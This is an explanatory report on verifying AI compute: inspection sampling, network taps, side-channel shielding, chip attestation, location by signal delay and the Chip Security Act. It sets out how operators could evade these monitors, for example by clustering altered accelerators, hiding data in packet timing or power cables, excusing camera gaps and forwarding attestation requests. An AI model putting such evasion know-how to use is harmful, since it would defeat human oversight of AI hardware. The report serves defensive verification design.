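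The operator can also choose where to put the altered devices. Opening a rack takes time, so inspectors may prefer to open a few racks and examine everything inside. This works very well if the 720 altered accelerators are in 720 different racks. Opening three racks at random then gives a 98% chance of finding at least one. But if the operator has put all 720 in ten racks, opening three gives only a 3% chance. Inspectors would need to open 258 racks to reach 95%, more than a quarter of the site. (The formula gives 299, but slightly fewer are enough because inspectors never pick the same rack twice.)

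Examining one randomly chosen accelerator in each of 299 racks gives inspectors at least a 95% chance of detection, however the operator has arranged the altered accelerators. But they must open 299 racks, which is disruptive. A cheating operator has a reason to group its altered accelerators, because accelerators that train a model together need fast links to one another. However, a whole rack doing secret work may be easier to notice from its power use or cables than the same number of accelerators scattered around the hall.

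Choosing racks at random helps only if the operator can't react to the choice. With a few hours' warning, it could swap the altered trays for clean ones. Inspectors should arrive unannounced and reveal their selection on the spot, and the cameras have to show that nobody touched the chosen racks between then and the inspection.

The number of devices inspectors can examine also depends on how closely they look. MIRI describes several levels of inspection. A visual check from outside takes so little effort that inspectors can cover most of a site's pods. Opening a server takes it out of service for a while but can reveal an undeclared hard drive, which an operator might use to keep data it was supposed to wipe. X-rays can show where a component differs from a known good example. The most thorough method is to remove the hardware for destructive testing in a laboratory, where inspectors have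 almost unlimited time.

MIRI assumes that a rack costs $4 million, so destroying ten to inspect them would cost about $40 million. If the operator had altered one rack in 100, the ten would include an altered one less than 10% of the time. MIRI is also unsure whether even destructive examination would favour the inspectors over a state that had hidden something in the supply chain. It suggests destroying only components that are cheap to replace and make good hiding places.

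### Deterring a covert adversary

Even a 10% chance of detection may be enough to deter a covert adversary. Cankaya, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, reasons that cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. For instance, if a state would lose four times as much by getting caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any detection probability above 25% should deter it.

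A covert adversary is much cheaper to guard against than an attacker who doesn't mind being seen, because it has to escape detection every time it cheats. A thief who tries to break into a bank every night needs to succeed only once, so the bank has to stop every attempt. But if an operator breaks an agreement every month and each monthly inspection has a 20% chance of catching it, the chance of catching it within a year is 93%. The verifier can therefore combine several cheap, imperfect checks, and Cankaya hopes to keep the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%.

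Cankaya concedes that an adversary can rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that work. The real chance of detection may then be much lower than the designers calculated, although the adversary still has to get past all the checks at once on every attempt. A more basic weakness is that the reasoning holds only if the penalty outweighs the gain. A government that expected secret AI development to give it a decisive military advantage might accept a high risk of getting caught.

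The proposed system combines guarded premises with network taps, which record fingerprints of the data traffic. Cankaya sorts its physical parts by how much attention they need:

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; the outer perimeter; the cables of the verifier's taps and sensors; suspicious radio or sound from the servers |
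| Inspected at random | Simple optical parts that control where data can go; whether the verifier's sensors work as agreed; who made each monitoring device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Chips that the party relying on them did not make and assemble in its own country; software that this party neither wrote at home nor can prove correct mathematically |

The last row is strict because an inspector may not be able to find sabotage inside a chip. Cankaya cites researchers who planted a flaw by changing the tiny chemical impurities that control how silicon conducts, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Cankaya therefore has each party rely on its own simple devices and compare the results. Guards and inspectors then have to make sure that the right devices are in place, with the right cables attached, and that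 nobody has replaced them, but they don't have to understand the chips.

This design relies heavily on physical security. Cankaya regards seals, physically unclonable functions and signing keys as useful extra layers, but doubts that anyone will soon build hardware that can be left unguarded and still reliably reveal tampering by a state. The proposal is a working draft. Cankaya invites corrections from security experts and describes its analysis of possible attacks as under-developed.

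### False alarms and deniable faults

A sample large enough to catch a careful cheat is also likely to include false alarms when the operator is honest. If a check wrongly flags one clean device in 1,000, a sample of 299 devices has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a sample of 2,995 has a 95% chance. Cankaya warns that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence.

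A second, independent test of the flagged device would remove most random errors, since only one clean device in a million would fail both. It would not clear devices with a harmless difference that fails every test, such as a batch of boards with a component from a different supplier. Cankaya therefore wants extensive trials before deployment to learn what typical false alarms look like. This work has hardly begun for some checks. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest that a data centre is training an AI model.

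A cheating operator can also exploit genuine faults. If cameras sometimes fail, it can switch one off and blame the power supply, and if the verifier always accepts such explanations, the risk of detection no longer deters cheating. The verifier could count faults and look more closely at a site whose cameras fail five times as often as those elsewhere, even if each failure has a plausible excuse. The agreement could also hold the operator responsible for any gap in the footage, for example by making it pay for a full recount of the room.

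Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until it is clear whether the cause is error or malice, but does not say how the procedure should be designed. Baker and colleagues list steps the verifier could take: ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, and finally impose partial penalties. The early steps require little effort, so the verifier can use them often without accusing anyone.

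Proof of a violation may not show whether the company renting the chips, the data centre's operator or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators and host governments to report violations that they could reasonably have detected. If a company cheated, the government could direct blame at it by reporting the violation, but would look complicit if it stayed silent. Even a report may not settle who was responsible, since a government could let a company take the blame to protect a programme of its own.

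### Inspectors as spies

The prover has good reason to fear its inspectors, because in Cankaya's worst case the verifier is also a hostile state that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

Nuclear states have admitted each other's inspectors for decades. Baker and colleagues note that host representatives accompany the inspectors at all times. Under START, the host could also cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A data centre could similarly cover cables and labels irrelevant to the inspection. Cankaya would also let the prover insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and would watch one another.

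The verifier's equipment can also be restricted. In Cankaya's design, the sensors that listen for suspicious radio or sound send the verifier only an alarm. But a device could be rigged to report faults deliberately, each passing one bit, a yes or no, to the verifier. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, above which the prover could suspect spying. The limit would also discourage the verifier from harassing an honest operator with false alarms.

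Some conflict between secrecy and inspection would remain. A surprise visit leaves an operator little time to hide altered chips, but also little time to cover legitimate secrets. Taking hardware to a laboratory improves the chance of finding a hidden device but increases the risk that the laboratory recovers data. Inspectors will also remember what they have seen, even if they were escorted. These risks are easier to accept if inspectors examine a few hundred randomly chosen devices than if they have free access to the hall.

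### How feasible the checks are

Scher and Thiergart seem at first to disagree with Baker and colleagues about physical checks. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of three measures as "high": a register of chips and their locations, which they think would take less than a year to set up; jointly monitored fences and gates, which would take less than two years; and tamper-evident chips, including seals and video surveillance, which would take one to five. They rate chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them only "medium".

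Scher and Thiergart call the assumptions behind these ratings very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. "High" means that they know of no major technological obstacle, and they assume worldwide political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Baker and colleagues class cameras and checks of building plans as supplementary methods. In their scheme, a method is supplementary if it is too limited to do any of the verifier's main tasks alone, or if a state could clearly get around it even when it works well. But their main methods include tracking chips from factory to destruction, which would rely on inspections, perhaps with cameras to help.

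The two assessments measure different things and are largely compatible. Scher and Thiergart estimate how hard a check is to build, while Baker and colleagues consider how much a verifier could conclude from it if the prover were a determined state. A camera, for example, is easy to install but fairly easy to deceive if used alone. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues' stricter test matters more, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. But cameras, seals and gates could be in place years before more sophisticated monitoring hardware is ready, and they will also be needed to protect that hardware.

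## Limiting the signals and data that leave the building

Guards, gates and seals stop people and objects, but the results of a forbidden computation can leave as data without anyone carrying them out. Several proposals would therefore put network taps on every declared cable out of the data centre. However, an operator with a hidden cable or radio link could run a secret job and collect the results while the taps recorded nothing unusual. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a tap in detail, but it assumes that someone is monitoring the site closely enough to force all traffic through the tap, and it leaves that monitoring to others.

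### What a network tap records

The fingerprints that these taps record are hashes, which are short numbers computed from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can recover the data from its hash.

A customer's question to an AI model usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. The question then passes through the tap on its way to the accelerators, and the answer passes through it on the way out. In Cankaya's version, the tap hashes the traffic in portions, without interpreting the content or detecting where one message ends and the next begins. It sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover an identical copy of this stream. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else, so the two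 sides don't need a chip that both of them trust. Each side records when the hashes arrive, because the last digits of a timestamp sent by the tap could carry a hidden message.

The questions, answers and model weights stay inside the building. The prover stores the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers at the prover's site. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared computation and check whether the rules allow it. The verifier receives only a result in an agreed format, which may be just the list of hashes that passed.

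If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty.

Taps at the edge of the building are cheap because relatively little traffic crosses it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that 256 Nvidia H100s serving a chatbot would produce 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it packaging, that is about 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which scales to about 600 Gb/s for 200,000 accelerators. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000. That is roughly 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which uses the same type of server.

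Taps on the internal network would show more of what the accelerators are doing, but would have to handle far more traffic. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between accelerators would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of the data centre, and expects them to record only random samples. Within a rack such as the NVL72, the accelerators communicate over copper, which is much harder to tap. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole frontier training run could finish without sending any traffic through a tap placed between pods.

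Taps at the edge are therefore the most practical starting point. They make it hard to get a secret job's results out unrecorded, but they can't stop the job from running.

### Hidden messages in recorded traffic

An operator could also try to hide data in the traffic that passes through the tap, either in packet values that the sender can choose freely or in the gaps between packets. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the device at the edge overwrite those values and change the timing. The new values have to be random, because predictable ones would help attackers hijack connections. But if the prover or the verifier chose them alone, that party could use them to send messages. Each would therefore commit to a secret number before either reveals it, and the device would use a combination of the two.

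Hidden data is harder to remove from the answers themselves, because an AI model can give many acceptable answers to the same question. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes checking how well a permitted computation predicts each token of an answer. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden data. Cankaya roughly estimates that edge taps could limit hidden data to about 100 bits per second, but nobody has tested this on real data centre traffic. Cankaya calls this figure the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough on their own.

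Parts of this technology are in use or have been built in a laboratory. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of similar devices to record and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but they did not design it for use between two parties that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their own device in a few months.

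### Signal, noise and channel capacity

Some paths out of the building bypass the taps. MIRI's survey of side channels covers radio waves and light, sound travelling through air, solids and cooling water, electrical signals in power cables and pipes, and extra signals in optical fibres. People can also carry data out. Published experiments have leaked data at rates from a few bits per second to several million. Blocking every path would be extremely expensive, so MIRI aims to keep their data rates too low to be useful.

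The Shannon–Hartley law gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably:

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and the noise at the receiver. The law applies to any transmitter, however skilled the other side's engineers are, but to use it the verifier has to know how strong the signal and the noise could be.

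Shielding lowers S, and a device that deliberately emits noise raises N. Engineers measure both effects in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of 100. The decibels from shielding and noise add together.

MIRI works out what it would take to hold a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second (kb/s). C/B is then 10<sup>3</sup>/10<sup>9</sup>, or one millionth, and solving the equation for S/N gives

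S/N = 2<sup>0.000001</sup> − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 dB below it.

Suppose a hidden transmitter's signal would reach the receiver exactly as strong as the natural background noise. Shielding and added noise could then reduce the channel's capacity as follows.

| Measures | Signal compared with noise | Capacity of a 1 GHz channel |
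|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 1 Gb/s |
| 40 dB of shielding | 10,000 times weaker | 144 kb/s |
| 40 dB of shielding and 22 dB of added noise | 1.6 million times weaker | 0.9 kb/s |

Spreading the same signal over a wider band would gain the operator almost nothing, as long as the noise covered the extra frequencies just as densely. But a transmitter 100 times as powerful could get about 91 kb/s past the measures in the last row, so the verifier also needs sensors near the racks to detect such a transmitter.

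The added noise could drown out the signal for those sensors too. MIRI suggests two solutions, both of which require the verifier to control the noise as well as the sensors. The verifier can pause the noise briefly at moments the operator can't predict, or have the sensor subtract the noise, since exactly what the source emits is known. Subtraction has reduced noise by 39 dB in ordinary radio equipment.

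### MIRI's design for an eight-rack pod

In May 2026 MIRI applied these ideas to a pod of eight NVL72 racks, which hold 576 accelerators. Its design adds the following defences to an existing data centre.

| Path | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Radio waves | A sheet-metal enclosure around the pod, metal sheets between racks, deliberate noise and listening antennas |
| Power cables | Filters, plus noise at the frequencies that the filters let through |
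| Metal pipes and cooling water | Electrical connections from the pipes and water to the enclosure |
| Optical fibres | Equipment controlled by the verifier that receives the light and sends out a fresh copy, or sensors that look for unexpected light |
| Sound | Air gaps, vibration-absorbing mounts, and a tank in which the cooling water falls through air |

Air, water and cables each pass through the enclosure wall in a duct with at least two right-angled bends. A transparent water tank would also expose any cable hidden in the pipes. An inspector can test the enclosure by switching on a noise source inside and measuring how much of the noise escapes. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect the whole installation.

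Power cables are one of the harder paths to close. A filter has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters leave a band of several kilohertz open above it. For a band 10 kilohertz wide, MIRI calculates that each cable could carry 10 to 67 kb/s, depending on the noise. The pod's 64 cables could together carry 640 kb/s to 4.3 Mb/s, far above the limit MIRI is aiming for. MIRI expects added noise to cut each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. But at 50 b/s each, 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kb/s, using up much of an allowance of a few kilobits per second before counting any other path.

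MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod at worldwide scale. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of a pod's eight racks. The range is wide partly because the best power filters are currently made and tested mostly by hand, and MIRI found it hard to estimate what mass production would cost.

A pod used for training might well cost more to protect. A self-contained pod that only runs finished models needs a handful of devices to receive and resend its outside traffic, but a training pod needs hundreds. MIRI estimates that these devices cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. Even 1% of $32 million is $320,000, so the estimate for parts seems a better fit for a pod that serves customers than for one that trains a large model. MIRI offers a cheaper alternative for fibres, in which a shared sensor checks different fibres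 at random.

Guards and destructive inspections also cost extra. For the imaginary 1,000-rack site in the previous section, the parts would cost about $4 million to $19 million, while destructively inspecting ten racks would cost $40 million. Staffing ten guard posts around the clock takes at least 42 people working 40 hours a week, who would cost $6.3 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. These sums are small compared with the $4 billion price of the racks, but the parts may be the cheapest element of the scheme.

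The design is based on a three-week study of published research, and MIRI did not build a prototype. MIRI expects governments to want a prototype, and to have a team try to defeat it, before they rely on the design. Cankaya's working paper still lists the main components as open problems, including mass-producible filters and enclosures and a demonstration of sensors working alongside deliberate noise. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio waves and power cables, since even unmodified equipment can leak data through them.

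The cost estimate doesn't cover the problem of repairs. At the failure rates discussed earlier, technicians would have to open the enclosure about 6 to 58 times a year for faulty accelerators alone. If the enclosure provides the 40 dB of shielding in the earlier example, opening a door could raise the limit from 0.9 kb/s to about 9 Mb/s. An hour with the door open could then leak as much data as nearly 14 months with it shut. The operator might have to shut down the pod before each repair, and inspectors would want to watch.

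### How much a few kilobits per second can carry

MIRI's low cost estimate depends on tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second. Whether that is acceptable depends on what data the operator wants to move out of the building.

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each contains 560 billion bits, which would take more than three and a half years to leave the building at 5 kb/s. MIRI also considers such rates useless for ordinary training across many machines and borderline useless for running a single model across separate machines.

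But 5 kb/s adds up to 54 megabytes a day, enough for about nine million English words. A 256-bit secret key would take about a twentieth of a second to send.

The limit severely restricts an operator running a secret commercial service. At two bytes per token, 5 kb/s carries about 310 tokens a second, less than 0.1% of what Cankaya's example of 256 accelerators can produce. The limit restricts secret research much less, because a cluster could work on a weapons design or a new training method for a month and send out only a few pages of conclusions. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be an operator secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. This too may require little data transfer, since the model is already inside and both the instructions and the results may be short.

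Other defences would have to limit secret work. The verifier could check at random moments how busy the accelerators are, or regularly have their memory filled with random data, which would erase any such work in progress. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours. Frequent wipes would use up a good deal of the operator's computing time.

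Whether the tolerance applies to each pod or to the whole site also matters. If each of the imaginary site's 125 pods leaked 5 kb/s, the total would be 625 kb/s, and the 70-billion-parameter model could leave its pods in about ten days. The operator would still have to collect the pieces and get them past the outer wall, so the building needs its own limit on total leakage.

The tolerance can't apply to the isolated computers that check the prover's data for the verifier. They handle model weights and customers' data, and some run the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from them could matter. However, these computers might fill only three racks, which would make much stricter protection affordable.

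### Secrecy rules in the SL5 draft

A developer protecting its own models from spies can't accept such a leak either, so the draft SL5 standard is much stricter than MIRI's design about what may leave the building.

The draft requires the walls of a Red Zone, the hardened area described earlier, to block radio signals. It also bans wireless devices and requires equipment that smooths the power supply, so that nobody can learn anything by measuring it from outside.

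The machines that handle the protected weights sit in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Weight Enclave, a separate network inside the Red Zone. Their racks need their own shielding, specified to weaken signals by 100 dB, or a factor of ten billion, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This would meet MIRI's target of 62 dB below the noise even if the signal were 6,000 times stronger than the noise before shielding. Enclosures of this standard already exist, and MIRI cites tests in which some reached 100 dB over part of that range. But AI racks need large openings for power, cooling and fibres, which make 100 dB harder to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether to require the full figure.

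The SL5 network is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. Inside it, a hardware device caps the rate at which data can leave each Weight Enclave. The cap is meant to make stealing the weights take too long, even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the cap.

To make a model of one trillion one-byte parameters take ten years to leave, for example, the cap would have to be about 25 kilobits per second. Serving customers from the 256 accelerators in Cankaya's example would require about 30,000 times that rate, which would let the whole model leave in less than three hours. Removing the packaging around each token would cut the traffic to about 6 megabits per second, but the model could still leave in 15 days.

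A strict cap is therefore hard to combine with a busy public service, though it may suit a developer that mainly uses its model for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest keeping outputs small by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only a research plan for less capable models to carry out. A cheating operator could use the same methods to fit more useful output into a few kilobits per second.

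Limiting bandwidth in hardware has some experimental support, though for a different purpose. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. MIRI's experiments found that such limits can separate training from the use of finished models.

The developer installs the shielding and sets the cap, so a treaty verifier could not rely on them. The draft's rules might also hinder verification. It bans conferencing cameras and microphones and all wireless devices from the Red Zone, while MIRI's design would put the verifier's noise sources and antennas beside the racks. A fibre carrying hashes to a foreign government would also be an outside connection. A site subject to both sets of requirements would need exceptions, and the developer would have to make sure that the verifier's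 equipment wasn't being used to spy on it.

### Training across several sites

The draft's most burdensome rule may be that each Weight Enclave must fit inside a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves at different facilities, but can't connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

Drives can carry a lot of data. A van that takes two hours to deliver two terabytes averages about 2.2 Gb/s, but the delay makes it difficult to train a model across sites this way. Groups of accelerators that train a model together normally exchange updates at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, two sites that exchange drives once a day would each take 8,640 steps between exchanges. Their copies of the model would diverge, and current training methods are not designed for that. Each delivery could also take a complete, though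 encrypted, copy of the weights out of the building.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that this rule may make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and exchange updates once a day on physical media. Otherwise, a developer would have to put all the accelerators for a training run at one site. That site would need enough power for all of them, and a single attack on it could stop the whole run.

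The rule may be less of a burden for neighbouring buildings. The draft allows encrypted connections between buildings if the cables run through hardened conduits with alarms, though it doesn't say clearly whether a campus counts as a single facility. For sites far apart, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether any network link can be secure enough against a state, even one that passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. They might relax the rule if one can.

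Distributed training is also difficult to monitor under a treaty. Cankaya would draw the monitored boundary around the whole cluster used for a training run, or tap the very fast links inside it. If the cluster spans several cities, the boundary has to include the cables between them, and the verifier has to make sure nobody has tampered with hundreds of kilometres of fibre.

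## Tying each chip to the building it is supposed to be in

Walls, taps and shielding cover only the chips inside the building, so a verifier who receives a signed report from an accelerator also needs to know that the accelerator is in that building. Ordinary attestation can't show this, because the signature looks the same wherever the chip is.

### What chip makers leave to the building

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) explains that Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments encrypt memory, which protects against an attacker who only reads it. Neither company claims to protect against active tampering, in which an attacker interferes with the hardware while it runs. Researchers with physical access have defeated such protections for less than $1,000.

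The exclusion makes sense if the machine is in a well-guarded data centre, but a customer who connects over the internet cannot check that it is. Some descriptions of the technology omit this dependence. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, repeats one vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is more than the chip makers promise.

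### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues propose to fill the gap with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design that binds two kinds of evidence. One is the processor's attestation report, which shows what code is running and is backed by the processor's maker. The other comes from the server's trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that records which software the server started with. The data centre's owner signs a certificate stating that this TPM belongs to a machine on its premises.

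Asking for both reports is not enough. A dishonest operator could run the program in its own workshop and forward every TPM request to an honest server in a reputable data centre. Both reports would be genuine, but they would describe different machines. DCEA rules out this substitution in four steps:

1. As the server starts, it computes hashes of its basic software, including the hypervisor, which is the program that runs virtual machines. The TPM stores these hashes.
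2. The server creates a new signing key that works only while the stored hashes match an approved set. The TPM signs a statement linking this key to itself.
3. The protected program puts a hash of the new key into its own attestation report, so the processor's signature covers the key as well.
4. The verifier sends a single-use random number that both reports must include. It then checks the signatures, the owner's certificate and the key, and whether the two reports agree about the software.

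Two servers running the same software produce the same hashes, so matching hashes do not identify a machine. The owner's certificate identifies the machine, and the other checks tie the program to it. If the operator forwards requests to a different server, either the keys don't match or the altered software makes the signing key unusable. The verifier therefore has to know what the approved software does. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and the start-up software to be open source so outsiders can examine them.

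These steps apply when a customer rents a whole server. In a simpler version for customers who share servers, the cloud provider's software does part of the TPM's work, and the customer has to trust the provider more.

Rezabek and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an attacker who controls all the other software on the server gains no advantage over one facing an ideal processor that always reports truthfully whether it is in the cloud. They also built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and report that it adds little delay. AMD's processors can't yet record enough about the software that loads after launch. Arm's design has the necessary features, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no Arm hardware on sale with them.

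The prototype does not cover accelerators. Nvidia's checking service already compares a GPU's report with one from the main processor, so the GPU could in principle be added to the chain. But someone would have to show that the GPU and the processor are in the same server. Otherwise, an operator could repeat the substitution by pairing a processor in the right building with a GPU somewhere else.

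DCEA also requires the verifier to trust the makers of the processor and the TPM, and to assume that nobody tampered with the server before it arrived. Above all, the verifier must trust the data centre's owner to guard the machines and issue truthful certificates. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible when a bank's customers rely on Google, but much less so when the owner is suspected of breaking a treaty.

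DCEA does not measure where a server is. Rezabek and colleagues assume that sensitive keys are erased when hardware leaves the protected site. If the owner doesn't erase them, a server in a new location can keep producing reports that appear to come from the old one. Under a treaty, inspectors could issue the certificates themselves and cancel them when a server leaves, but they would need their own evidence that the server had not moved.

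A TPM's certificate often includes the cloud region, and an operator may not want to reveal which building it uses. Rezabek and colleagues suggest doing the comparison inside the protected program and releasing only a yes or no. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the site is on an approved list without revealing anything else, including which site it is.

### Certification by an outside body

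Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority other than a cloud provider could vouch for servers on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. They compare this to Apple's programme for checking the hardware in its private cloud, which handles AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices.

Apple says its staff inventory and photograph each server's components before sealing it, then check the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors this process. Apple then issues a certificate for that server, and a user's device won't send data to a server without one. These checks give customers some protection against a careless or dishonest employee, but because Apple itself issues the certificates, they wouldn't satisfy a rival government, which would want a certifier it had helped to choose.

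Certification can reflect things a chip can't measure, such as the quality of the guards, but certificates go out of date. If a certificate lasts a year and someone moves the server in the second week, the certificate is misleading for the remaining 50 weeks. A certifier with its own cameras and seals on the site could issue certificates that last only a day and renew them as long as it sees nothing wrong.

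### A signed inventory

A register of chips is more useful if each entry includes an identity that can be verified cryptographically. The manufacturer would sign a list of the identities of the chips it shipped. An inspector could then choose a slot, send the chip in it a random number and check that the signed reply matches the register entry for that slot.

Part of the technology for tying a chip to its building exists for main processors. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an organisation sign a statement that it owns a particular processor, which a verifier can compare with the identity in an attestation report. Rezabek and colleagues point out that this shows who owns the hardware but not whether the owner has altered the hypervisor. They also suggest a public register of signing keys, in which a duplicate key could reveal a cloned identity.

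Equipment can also go missing before anyone records it in the inventory. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes a method in which a server will not start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. Anyone who stole the server in transit would have to bypass this lock before using it.

An inspector who queries a chip at the rack gets much better evidence of its location than one who queries it over the internet. Even so, the tray could contain a device that forwards the query to a chip elsewhere. The inspector could disconnect the tray's network cables first, so that only a hidden cable or radio link could forward the query. Disconnecting the cables interrupts the tray's computation, so this method is better suited to a few hundred random checks than to a daily count of every chip.

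### Location by signal delay

Signal delay can locate a chip without a visit. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

For a round trip of 1 millisecond (ms), this gives 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. An operator can add delay but can't make light travel faster through the fibre. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. (Radio travels through air about 50% faster than light through fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for 150 km.)

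A circle with a radius of 100 km has an area of about 31,400 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium. Around a landmark in Singapore, it would include the data centres of Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Several landmarks in different directions would narrow the area, but not to one building. Every microsecond of uncertainty in the round trip adds 100 metres to the possible distance, so if the verifier doesn't know the chip's signing time to within 100 microseconds, the uncertainty is at least 10 km. Rezabek and colleagues also consider delay measurements too inaccurate for their purpose because of network noise, and object that satellite positioning needs extra hardware.

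For export controls, it is often enough to know a chip's region. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from a chip there would take at least about 20 ms to reach a Singapore landmark, counting from when the landmark sent its request. A reply within 1 ms would rule out Hainan, unless someone had extracted the chip's signing key and put it in a computer near the landmark.

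### The Chip Security Act

For more than a year and a half, Congress has been considering a bill that would make exporters verify where their chips are. The original *Chip Security Act* (Bill Huizenga's office, 2025) would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. A revised draft from July 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) extended the deadline to a year. It allowed location to be verified through periodic inventories at the approved site, certifications by American companies that control the chips, or replies to a landmark server. It also included a provision that the law should not be read as requiring a kill switch or location hardware on the chip.

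The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says this version might require exporters to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation here is a company's formal statement, not a signature from a chip. The Congressional Budget Office expected the extra work to occupy ten officials and cost $12 million up to 2031. It lists their tasks as work on regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports, and does not mention visits to data centres.

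By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding to the House's defence bill a version of the Act that begins with an official assessment of which mechanisms could reliably verify location. Congress was still considering chip legislation when Marketplace published *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) on 3 December.

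Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has no written confirmation of this and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found the signal-based option the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

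Nvidia itself has since begun to require some tracking. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain AI cloud providers outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has confirmed that the tool can show which country a chip is in.

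Site audits and location signals detect different kinds of cheating, but the bill treats them as alternatives. A signal can show within minutes that a chip has probably gone abroad, while an audit can find a chip that has moved to the building next door. The bill wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

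### Aarne's proposal for a joint record

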